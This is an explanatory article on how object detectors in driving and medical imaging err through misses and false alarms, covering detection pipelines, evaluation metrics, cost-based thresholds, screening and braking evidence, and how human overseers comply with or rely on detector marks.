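# Why understanding a detector's misses and false alarms matters for human oversight in driving and medical imaging

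## How an object detector errs and what its overseer has to catch

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds and labels objects in an image, such as a frame from a car's camera or an X-ray of a wrist. It outputs a box around each object it finds, with a class label ("car", "pedestrian", "fracture") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Carmakers use detectors to brake for pedestrians, and hospitals use them to mark suspicious spots on scans. Because detectors make mistakes, both fields usually rely on an overseer, a person who is supposed to notice and correct the errors.

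An object detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm (or false positive) is a mark where there is no such object. A miss (or false negative) is a real object that the detector does not mark. Although results tables list both as similar counts, they give the overseer quite different jobs because of how a detector produces its boxes and how many it discards before anyone looks.

### From an image to a few boxes

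A detector starts with far more boxes than it shows the user. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that two standard families of detector share. First, a neural network converts the pixels into a map of visual features. The detector then generates candidate boxes, which are regions that might contain an object. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, keeps the 1,000 most promising regions of a 640 by 480 pixel image. RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, skips that selection, so it has 163,206 candidates for the same image, nearly all of them patches of sky, wall or road.

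One component of the detector then adjusts the edges of each candidate box to fit more tightly, and another scores the box for every class the model covers and for "background", meaning none of them. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as the corner coordinates of the box, an objectness score (the probability that the box holds an object of any kind) and a list of class probabilities. Some detectors have no objectness score. Several in the YOLO family, a widely used line of fast one-stage detectors, multiply objectness by the class probability, so a box with objectness 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "car" gets a confidence of 0.72 that it holds a car.

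The detector then filters its candidate boxes twice. First, it drops every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold set by the developer. Second, it removes duplicates, since a single car typically produces a cluster of overlapping boxes. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, ranks the boxes of one class by score, keeps the top one, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the next remaining box. This works well unless two cars appear so close together in the image that their boxes overlap heavily, in which case it deletes a correct box. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues more generally that fixed thresholds and overlap rules ignore crowding and occlusion, and often discard valid detections or keep false ones.

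Newer designs drop part of this process. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that by default outputs at most 300 boxes per image, with no duplicate-removal step. An optional mode starts from 8,400 candidates and still needs that step, but is usually slightly more accurate. Each of the 300 boxes has a score, and someone still has to choose the score below which boxes are hidden.

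The overseer often sees only a few boxes drawn on the image. The detector can lose an object at any stage of its processing, and every such loss looks the same to the overseer, as an area with no box.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A detector almost never draws exactly the box that a human annotator drew, so researchers need a rule for when a box is close enough. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

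$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, separate boxes score 0, and the usual pass mark is 0.5. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 30 pixels, they share 7,000 pixels and cover 13,000, so their IoU is 0.54, which passes. If they are offset by 40 pixels, they share 6,000 and cover 14,000, so their IoU is 0.43, which fails.

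*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection for driving, describes a common way to match a detector's boxes to real objects. The evaluation program goes through the boxes from the highest score to the lowest and pairs each with the real object it overlaps most, provided the overlap is at least 0.5. A paired object is a hit. An unpaired box is a false alarm, as is any extra box on an object that is already paired. Real objects left unpaired at the end are misses.

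Under a strict overlap rule, a box that sits 40 pixels off counts as a false alarm and the car beneath it counts as a miss, although a driver looking at the screen would see only a slightly misplaced box on a car. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which tests detectors meant to warn visually impaired or distracted pedestrians about obstacles, treats an imprecise box as good enough for an alert. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) divide false alarms into boxes that centre on a real pedestrian but have the wrong size, boxes that lie close to a pedestrian but in the wrong place, and "ghost detections", which have nothing to do with any pedestrian. They argue that ghost detections disrupt an automated car the most. Evaluators in medical imaging can also loosen the matching rule. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image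 analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) lists criteria such as the distance between centres, or whether a predicted point falls inside the lesion. The false alarms that matter to an overseer are ghost detections, and the misses that matter are objects with no usable mark near them. Counts based on strict overlap will tend to overstate both.

Medical testing also uses a fourth count, the true negative or correct rejection, where there is nothing to find and the test reports nothing. This count does not exist in free search, where objects may be anywhere and in any number, because every image has infinitely many boxes that a detector ought not to draw (*Fracture Detection in Wrist X-ray Images Using Deep Learning-Based Object Detection Models*, 2021). One could lay a grid over the image and count the empty cells, but the result would depend on the grid. A detector that makes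 ten false alarms is right about 99% of 1,000 empty cells, but the same detector with the same ten false alarms is right about 99.99% of 100,000. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, therefore rules out accuracy and specificity (the share of negatives that a test gets right) for object detection.

Researchers often report false alarms per image because an object detector has no fixed list of things to judge, and so no total from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The free-response ROC curve, which is standard in medical work, plots the share of real objects found against the average number of false alarms per image. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025) uses it to score software that looks for items left inside patients after surgery. The difficulty goes away once somebody fixes the list, for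 example by asking whether each X-ray shows a fracture, or whether the detector marked each car that someone has already pointed out.

### Precision, sensitivity and the threshold

Detectors are evaluated mostly with two ratios, neither of which requires counting correct rejections. Precision is the share of displayed boxes that are correct. Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of real objects that the detector marks.

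$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Suppose a detector runs twice over a set of road images containing 100 vehicles, first with a high threshold and then with a low one.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85 | 94 |
| Misses | 15 | 6 |
| False alarms | 10 | 60 |
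| Boxes on screen | 95 | 154 |
| Precision | 85/95 = 89% | 94/154 = 61% |
| Sensitivity | 85/100 = 85% | 94/100 = 94% |

Lowering the threshold adds 59 boxes. Nine mark vehicles that had no box before, and the other 50 are wrong. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce sensitivity, because a low-scoring candidate never displaces a higher-scoring one in duplicate removal or matching. Precision usually falls, because lower-scoring candidates are more often wrong.

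Reducing misses can produce many false alarms in practice. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a camera check that confirms or rejects obstacles for a car that brakes by itself. At the very low threshold chosen for deployment, 0.025, sensitivity was 99.4% and precision was 66.4%. A threshold of 0.080 gave a better measured balance of the two, and above 0.100 sensitivity fell sharply. In the evening recordings, which included street lighting and reflective surfaces, the check still confirmed every real obstacle, but precision dropped to 26.9%, so nearly three in four confirmations were false.

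The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The sensitivity measured at any threshold holds only for images like the ones the developers measured it on. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses work by Oksuz and colleagues, who tuned a Faster R-CNN variant's thresholds on data like its training images and then ran it on a different driving dataset, where its errors were mostly misses. Overall sensitivity also averages over groups of very different sizes. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in the ROD test images, so a detector can have high overall sensitivity and, as *ROD-Dataset* points out, miss every fire hydrant. More worryingly, Feifel and colleagues found that the most common test subset of a standard pedestrian benchmark can leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

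### The overseers and their time

Drivers of assisted cars, who remain responsible while the system steers or brakes for them, have very little time to respond when the detector misses something. So do safety operators, whom companies seat behind the wheel of automated cars as a human backup. Feifel and colleagues calculate that at 30 km/h, automatic emergency braking has to detect a pedestrian at least 22 metres ahead, assuming a fairly slippery road and 0.4 seconds for the computer to process the image. The car covers that distance in about 2.6 seconds. When the detector misses the pedestrian, a person's reaction time replaces the computer's processing time, and every extra second the person needs to notice, decide and reach the brake adds 8.3 metres to the distance required.

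A remote assistant advises driverless cars from an office when their software cannot resolve a situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, with a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from abroad. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 per assistant, and adds that none of the seven companies that answered the senator's questions disclosed how often its assistants step in. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* summarises the company's account that assistants give advice when the driving software requests it and do not passively monitor live feeds. This matters more than the delay, because the software cannot request help with an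 object it has not registered, so a plain miss would never reach the assistant under this arrangement.

An overseer can give a wrong answer even when the question is good and the detector has already found the object. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Texas stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, and the car's software prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

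Unlike drivers, radiologists read still images and have no collision to avoid, so they can return to a doubtful area as often as their workload allows. But the objects they look for can be much harder to see than a truck on the road. An early tumour may be so faint that a trained reader looks straight at it without recognising it.

### Inspecting a box and searching where there is none

An overseer catches a false alarm by looking at a box and judging whether it contains a vehicle or, in medical imaging, a tumour. This work ends once all 95 boxes have been checked. Catching a miss means searching the unmarked rest of the image for an object that may not exist. The overseer can't be certain that this search is finished, for much the same reason that nobody can count correct rejections. Lowering the threshold in the example shifts work from searching to inspecting, because the overseer has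 50 more wrong boxes to dismiss and nine fewer vehicles to find unaided.

Noticing a miss differs from predicting one. A person notices a miss by seeing a cyclist who has no box, and predicts one by judging beforehand that the detector will fail to mark a cyclist like this. A person can have either ability without the other. A careful driver may see every vehicle on the road without knowing which ones the detector has registered, and an engineer may know that a detector is weak on half-hidden cyclists and still overlook one behind a van. When the boxes are shown on a screen, an overseer can notice a miss without having predicted it. Prediction becomes useful when there is no display, or no time to check it, because it gives the overseer a reason to look in a particular place or to take over early.

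*Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can predict an object detector's output on new images, a task psychologists call forward simulation. The 68 participants first clicked on every vehicle they could find in driving scenes, which measured their own eyesight and attention. They then saw scenes with a box around each real vehicle and clicked on the ones they thought the detector YOLOv5s would find, along with anything else they thought it would mark by mistake. After studying examples of the detector's hits, misses and false alarms, they repeated the prediction test on new scenes. They had become better at predicting false alarms but no better at telling the vehicles the detector would miss from those it would find. The study didn't test whether participants could notice vehicles missing from a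 display of the detector's boxes, so their scores may not reflect how well they would spot an unmarked truck on a real road.

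## Why a missed vehicle or tumour costs more than a false alarm

In the example of 100 vehicles, lowering the threshold let the detector find nine more and added 50 wrong boxes to the screen. Decision theory has a simple rule for judging whether such a trade is worthwhile, based on how much harm each kind of error does.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a candidate box holds a real object with probability p. If the detector marks it, the mark is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FA. If the detector leaves it unmarked, there is a miss with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Marking is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × C_FA is smaller than p × C_miss, which rearranges to

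$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) traces the threshold rule to a 2001 paper by Elkan and notes that equal costs give a threshold of 50%. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At the 1% threshold, 99 of every 100 borderline boxes will be wrong, but missing the one real object would cost as much as those 99 false alarms combined. Most displayed boxes score well above the threshold, so the share of wrong boxes on the whole screen is much lower.

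The rule can also be used backwards, to work out from an existing threshold how harmful people must consider a miss relative to a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Guidelines for radiologists tend to imply higher ratios. Masci, Giuliani and colleagues (2025), in *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice*, explain that the Fleischner Society, which issues guidance on chest imaging, sets its minimum size for following up a solid lung nodule (a small round spot) at 6 mm because the risk of cancer reaches about 1% there. This is the 99-to-1 case, although a false alarm here usually leads to a repeat scan, not a biopsy. In breast imaging, the usual threshold for a biopsy is a 2%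 risk, which implies a ratio of 49 to 1.

In the vehicle example, the lower threshold detects nine more vehicles but adds 50 false alarms, or about 5.6 for each extra vehicle. It is the better choice for someone who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but not for someone who thinks it is four times as bad.

All of this assumes that a score is a probability. In a calibrated detector, for example, 20% of the boxes scored at 0.2 really hold an object, but many models are not calibrated. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that with poorly calibrated or overconfident scores, a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees the intended error rates. The camera check for automatic braking described earlier ran at a threshold of 0.025. If that score were a probability, the threshold would mean its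 developers considered one miss as bad as 39 false alarms, but a score of 0.025 might correspond to a real chance of 1% or 20%.

### Missed cancers and needless recalls

When a screening programme misses a tumour, the harm comes from the delay until someone finds it. Researchers usually study this through interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The rate of these cancers was the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading. *Impact of digital breast tomosynthesis on screening performance and interval cancer rates*, a meta-analysis, compares 627 interval breast cancers with 2,511 found by screening. Of the interval cancers, 39.4% were grade 3, the most aggressive grade, compared with 17.7% of those found by screening. Cancer had spread to lymph nodes in the armpit in 43.8% of interval cases and 13.4% of screening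 cases. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a review of European registry studies, gives five-year survival of 91% to 94% for cancers found by screening and 77% to 84% for interval cancers and those in women who were not screened.

Those gaps do not measure the effect of a miss, because many interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists re-examine the screening images for 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour later appeared. They found obvious signs in 17% of cases, subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified a recall in 22%, only non-specific changes in 20%, and nothing to act on at the site in 41%. Tumours that surface between screenings also tend to grow fast,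 so these patients would do worse than average even with a perfect reader.

In some studies in the registry review, the survival gap shrank or disappeared once researchers adjusted for tumour size, lymph nodes, grade and similar factors. But this probably overcorrects, because a delay itself lets a tumour grow and reach the lymph nodes. The true harm of a miss lies somewhere between the raw gap and the adjusted one, and there is little direct evidence. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* covers 55,010 women screened at one UK site. Of the interval cancers that radiologists had missed, 48.3% were at stage IIA or beyond, compared with 36.7% of true interval cancers. There were only 29 missed cancers, so the difference could easily be chance.

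A false alarm in breast screening means a recall for more imaging and sometimes a needle biopsy. *Optimising data sharing whilst protecting participant privacy* reports that about 54,000 women in England go through this each year, or 3% of those screened. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false-positive screening test results* gives a figure of about 65,000, and cites reviews in which women were still more worried about breast cancer up to three years later.

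American programmes recall far more women. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, 10% to 12% of US screens lead to a recall, nearly half of women get at least one false positive over ten years, and the downstream cost is about $2.8 billion a year. After ten years of annual screening, 7% to 12% of women have had a biopsy that found no cancer. False alarms can also put women off screening. In one large US analysis, 77% of women returned after a clear result, compared with 61% after a false positive that led to short-interval follow-up. In another study, women who did not return after a false positive had about three times the odds of an interval cancer. Those women may have differed in other ways, but false alarms probably do some of their harm by leading women to skip screening that could have found a later tumour.

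### How many false alarms a miss is worth

It is hard to argue that one false alarm is worse than one miss. A false alarm can mean a few weeks of fear and a biopsy, while a miss can give a cancer another year or two to spread. But screening produces many more false alarms than misses, so a programme has to weigh many false alarms against each miss. Wang and colleagues describe a Japanese trial in which adding ultrasound to mammography raised the number of cancers found from three to five per 1,000 screens and caused 37 more false-positive recalls, or about 18 for each extra cancer. In women with very dense breasts, adding MRI cut interval cancers from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens and caused about 80 false positives, or 32 for each interval cancer avoided. Under the threshold rule, the ultrasound is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 18 false alarms, and the MRI only if it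 does more harm than 32, leaving aside the cost of the scans.

The trade-offs people say they would accept vary widely. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between imaginary screening programmes with different numbers of benefits and harms per 1,000 people. From these choices they estimated a weight of −0.022 for each extra false negative and −0.002 for each extra false positive. The ratio is about 11 to 1, but it could be anywhere from 9 to 15 because the second figure is heavily rounded. The programmes had 200 to 500 false positives but only 1 to 50 false negatives, and over those ranges the two harms mattered about equally, each accounting for between a fifth and a quarter of the influence on people's choices.

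In an older experiment on bowel cancer, *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, participants accepted a median of 2,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. Patients accepted 4,250 and professionals 1,250. These numbers are high largely because the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding an extra 10% of the cancers means 20 more per 100,000 people, while lowering specificity by 45 percentage points means about 45,000 more false positives. Dennison and colleagues also counted deaths as a separate outcome, with a weight of at least −0.27 each, so their figure for a false negative leaves out much of what makes a missed cancer frightening. The two studies' ratios therefore measure slightly different things, and neither can settle what threshold a hospital should use.

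### Tumours that were better left unfound

In cancer screening, a hit isn't always a good outcome, although the threshold rule treats it as one. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis and, unlike a false alarm, it involves a real tumour. The patient gets surgery or other treatment they didn't need, and nobody can tell afterwards that it was unnecessary. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* notes that once doctors find ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, they always treat it, so every overdiagnosed case is also overtreated.

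*Mammographic screening* gives estimates of overdiagnosis ranging from 0% to 54%. It also gives a projection that, among women aged 50 to 74 who attend every two years, about one in seven cancers found by screening would be overdiagnosed.

Overdiagnosis lowers the average cost of a miss. If a share q of real tumours are harmless, and treating one of those needlessly costs C_over, then the average benefit of marking a real tumour is

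$$(1-q)\,C_{miss} - q\,C_{over}$$

Suppose missing a dangerous tumour is as bad as 99 false alarms, and overtreating a harmless one is as bad as 20. If q, the share of detected tumours that are harmless, is one in seven, the average benefit of detection drops from 99 to 82 false alarms and the threshold rises from 1% to 1.2%. If q is 54%, the top of the range, the benefit drops to about 35 and the threshold rises to 2.8%. In both cases, a miss is still much worse than a false alarm. The adjustment is likely to be larger for the extra lesions a detector picks up when its threshold is lowered, if faint early lesions are more often harmless than obvious ones.

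### Collisions and needless braking

In a car, the worst result of a miss is a collision. The usual result of a false alarm is that the car brakes for nothing, which is unpleasant and can end in a rear-end crash, since the driver behind has no reason to expect a stop. US regulators have opened investigations into cars that do this. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, developed separate measures for the two errors, and both start from the same question of how hard the car would need to brake. For a stationary object at distance R, a car with speed v and a reaction time t needs a deceleration of

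$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t)}$$

An automated car travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) must brake at 0.7 m/s² to stop for a parked car 50 metres ahead, if it reacts in the 0.3 seconds that Kaul and colleagues allow. Passengers would barely notice that braking. If the parked car is only 10 metres ahead, the automated car must brake at 4.2 m/s², just above the 4 m/s² at which Kaul and colleagues class a miss as critical. If the system misses the parked car at that distance, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit it before braking.

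A miss is measured by the highest deceleration the car would have needed while the object went undetected. A false alarm is measured by the average braking demand multiplied by its duration, which gives the total speed lost unnecessarily. A loss of 2.5 m/s counts as critical. In one recording, a phantom car stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand was mild at any moment, but it added up to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) for a car travelling at only about 29 km/h.

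Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three detection systems on two public driving datasets. The table gives two of the systems' results for cars. One system uses only lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and the other also uses cameras.

| Dataset and system | Misses | False alarms | Critical misses | Critical false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, lidar only (AB3DMOT) | 3,252 | 36,239 | 696 | 4,816 |
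| nuScenes, lidar and cameras (BEVFusion) | 3,865 | 3,440 | 919 | 454 |
| Argoverse 2, lidar only (AB3DMOT) | 9,074 | 56,614 | 2,024 | 312 |
| Argoverse 2, lidar and cameras (BEVFusion) | 8,617 | 7,490 | 1,827 | 100 |

With lidar alone, false alarms greatly outnumber misses on both datasets. On nuScenes, critical false alarms also outnumber critical misses, by seven to one. On Argoverse 2, critical misses outnumber critical false alarms, partly because most of the false alarms there vanish too quickly to slow the car much. Whether misses do more damage in total therefore depends on the detector, the roads and how long the false alarms last. Adding cameras removes most of the false alarms, and critical misses then outnumber critical false alarms on both datasets.

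In the table's critical columns, one miss is worse than one false alarm, because needing to brake at 4 m/s² for a car the system hasn't detected is dangerous, while losing 2.5 m/s of speed is a nuisance. But the collision check doesn't account for lanes, and about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, many on the far side of the road. All the systems also ran at the same score threshold of 0.1, and a different threshold would change every number in the table.

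### Scoring a miss by what it does to the drive

Most errors matter little. In tests by Kaul and colleagues, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical levels. Standard scores can't reflect this, because sensitivity drops by the same amount whether the missed object is a distant parked car in another lane or a pedestrian in front of the bumper. Several research groups have therefore tried to weight each error by how dangerous it is.

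The best-known attempt, planning KL-divergence (PKL), comes from Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will go next, given a map and the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, first with the real objects and then with the ones the detector found, and measure how far the two predictions differ:

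$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{real objects}) \;\|\; p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\,\big)$$

Here x is the car's position at a time Δ after the present moment t, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that the sum covers the next four seconds. A perfect detector scores 0. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, a standard driving score barely changed with which vehicles they deleted, but PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also showed online workers pairs of scenes on which the two scores disagreed and asked which set of errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although some comments suggest that not everybody understood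 the task.

PKL does not always rank misses as the worst errors. The worst moment it identified for a leading detector was a false alarm directly in front of the car, which made the planner expect a stop where the car should have kept going. Most of the other moments it ranked worst also included a nearby false alarm. These rankings do not show that false alarms are more harmful than misses, because a large change in the planned path does not necessarily mean great harm. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) criticises PKL on these grounds, arguing that it ignores context and misjudges how serious errors are in many common traffic situations. Stopping for an object that isn't there and driving on towards an undetected pedestrian can both produce a large divergence, and PKL has no term for what the car hits.

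Other metrics include potential harm directly in the score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision with it could cause. *EPSM* (2025) uses a statistical model for each type of object to estimate how severe a collision would be, and treats collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, separately from those between vehicles. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only unoccluded objects that significantly affect the car's path. This gives a cleaner score but leaves out occluded objects, which are often the ones a driver most needs help with.

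Most of these weightings are supported by little more than plausible reasoning about danger. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) provides somewhat more evidence for its metric, which places simple geometric conditions on the detector's boxes. The paper compares the metric with collision rates in a simulator where the car reacts to what it detects.

### How people rate misses and false alarms

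People seem to weight misses by danger even when told not to. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments, each with 33 participants, most with no railway background. They watched sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with a red highlight over each person that an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand, without an AI. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. An instruction video told them that its only job was to detect people and that it could not judge whether anyone was at risk.

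In Experiment 1, sequences with every person highlighted got a mean rating of 95. The mean fell to 66 when the detector missed people who were hard to see, because they were small, half-hidden or in an odd posture, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Most of the penalty was therefore for missing someone at all, and it was only 12 points smaller when the person was hard to see. The missed person's position mattered most. Among the hard-to-see cases, the mean was 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 when they were far away and clear of the tracks. Participants may have been more lenient about hard-to-see people partly because they judged them to be in less danger, since a tiny figure is usually far away and the train may still have time to stop.

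Experiment 2 replaced the obvious misses with false alarms, such as a highlight on a safety vest or a poster. False alarms got a mean rating of 79 and misses 65. But almost none of the false alarms were on the tracks, while many of the missed people were. When Müller compared only errors away from the tracks, misses still got lower ratings at close range (69 against 78), but there was no significant difference at medium or long distance. On this evidence, whether people consider a miss worse than a false alarm depends on whether someone could get hurt.

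In Experiment 3, sequences with only misses were rated 71.5 and those with misses and a false alarm 65.1, so the false alarm lowered the rating by only about 6 points. In Experiment 2, a false alarm on its own lowered it by about 16. Evaluators who have already marked a detector down for a miss may barely notice additional false alarms, so their ratings could be a poor guide to how many false alarms it makes.

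The raters' focus on danger limits how useful their ratings are for a safety audit, because they graded the detector on avoiding collisions when its task was to find people. A detector that regularly missed distant people could still get a good rating. Participants also had advantages that an overseer on a moving train or in a car lacks. They saw each original image next to the highlighted one, had as long as they liked, and could go back and change their answers.

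## How people respond to a detector's marks and to their absence

The threshold determines how many marks an overseer sees, but the harm from misses and false alarms depends partly on how people react to marks and to their absence. A radiologist can dismiss a correct mark, and a driver can notice a cyclist that the detector missed. Psychologists have studied these reactions mostly with simpler alarms, such as a voice that warns of a failing gauge.

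### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting as if an object is there because the detector marked it, as when a radiologist recalls a patient or a driver brakes. Reliance means acting as if nothing is there because the detector marked nothing, as when the radiologist moves on to the next scan. A person can do a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a radiologist who follows up every mark may still search unmarked scans as carefully as they would without the detector.

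A rational user's compliance with marks should depend only on the share of marks that are right (the positive predictive value), and reliance on their absence only on the share of unmarked cases that are clear (the negative predictive value). Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler compare real behaviour with this standard in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Objects the detector missed in other images don't affect how likely a given mark is to be right, and false alarms on other images don't affect how likely an unmarked image is to be clear.

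Both shares follow from Bayes' theorem. If a fraction π of scans contain a cancer, the detector marks a fraction s of those (its sensitivity) and a fraction f of the healthy ones, then

$$P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{mark}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)} \qquad P(\text{clear}\mid\text{no mark}) = \frac{(1-f)(1-\pi)}{(1-f)(1-\pi) + (1-s)\,\pi}$$

Take a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 scans, and a detector with 90% sensitivity that marks 5% of healthy scans. Over 10,000 scans, the counts are:

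| | Cancer | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Unmarked | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |

Of the 551 marked scans, 54 (about 10%) contain a cancer, while 99.94% of the unmarked scans are clear. Radiologists use a 2% threshold for a breast biopsy, so a 10% chance of cancer is easily enough to act on and a 0.06% chance is far too low. A rational user would therefore take the marks seriously, even though about nine in ten are wrong, and would also trust the unmarked scans.

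### Why trusting an unmarked scan is reasonable and still dangerous

In the same table, six of the 60 cancers are among the unmarked scans. A reader who trusts the detector and stops searching those scans will be correct on 9,443 of them, but the reader and detector together can then find at most 54 cancers, however skilled the reader is. To find the other six, the reader would have to search about 1,575 unmarked scans per cancer.

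The share of unmarked scans that are clear is also a poor guide to how good the detector is. If its sensitivity dropped to 50%, it would miss 30 cancers, and 99.7% of unmarked scans would still be clear. If it broke and marked nothing, the figure would be 99.4%. The figure is high mainly because cancer is rare. A reader who judges the detector by experience would struggle to tell whether it was working normally, weakened or broken, since nearly every unmarked scan turns out fine and a missed cancer may not surface for a year or more.

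Readers can weigh a detector's output against what they see instead of trusting it completely or ignoring it. But when the detector leaves a scan unmarked, even a perfectly rational reader would need stronger evidence to reach the same level of suspicion. Without a detector, the chance of cancer starts at 0.6%, and raising it to 2% takes visible evidence that is 3.4 times as likely with cancer as without it. On an unmarked scan, the evidence must be 32 times as likely. The reader would therefore let some faint shadows pass that would otherwise have led to a recall.

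That calculation assumes that the detector's misses are unrelated to what the reader finds difficult. If the detector mostly misses faint tumours, a faint shadow is what a missed cancer would look like, and the reader would be wrong to discount it. Some readers feel reassured by an unmarked mammogram, perhaps more than even this calculation would justify.

### What false alarms and misses do to each response

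Real users do not keep the two responses as separate as the theory recommends. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's reading left a safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the safe range changed on every 30-second trial, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. The reading left the range on half of the trials.

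One group had no help. The other three heard a spoken alert that, over 80 trials, made either no errors, 32 false alarms or 32 misses. The researchers told participants in advance whether their alert was reliable and, if not, which error to expect.

| Alert | Alerts that were right | Silent trials with no failure | Time to respond to a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s |
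| 32 false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s |
| 32 misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Participants whose alert often missed failures responded to it as quickly as those with a perfect alert. False alarms made responses about four times slower, probably because participants checked the gauge before pressing the key. These participants were even slower than the unaided group, which took 0.91 seconds on the same trials.

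Dixon and colleagues used the joystick task to measure how much people relied on the alert. Someone who trusts the alert can ignore the gauge until the alert sounds, so poor tracking before any alert suggests that the person was watching the gauge anyway. Average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone alert and no more than 131 with a perfect alert or no alert. Participants with the miss-prone alert had good reason to watch the gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures that the alert missed.

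With the false-alarm-prone alert, tracking error was 243. These participants had no reason to watch the gauge when the alert was silent, because it never missed a failure, but they seem to have watched it anyway. False alarms therefore lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. The difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that false alarms reduce reliance more than misses do.

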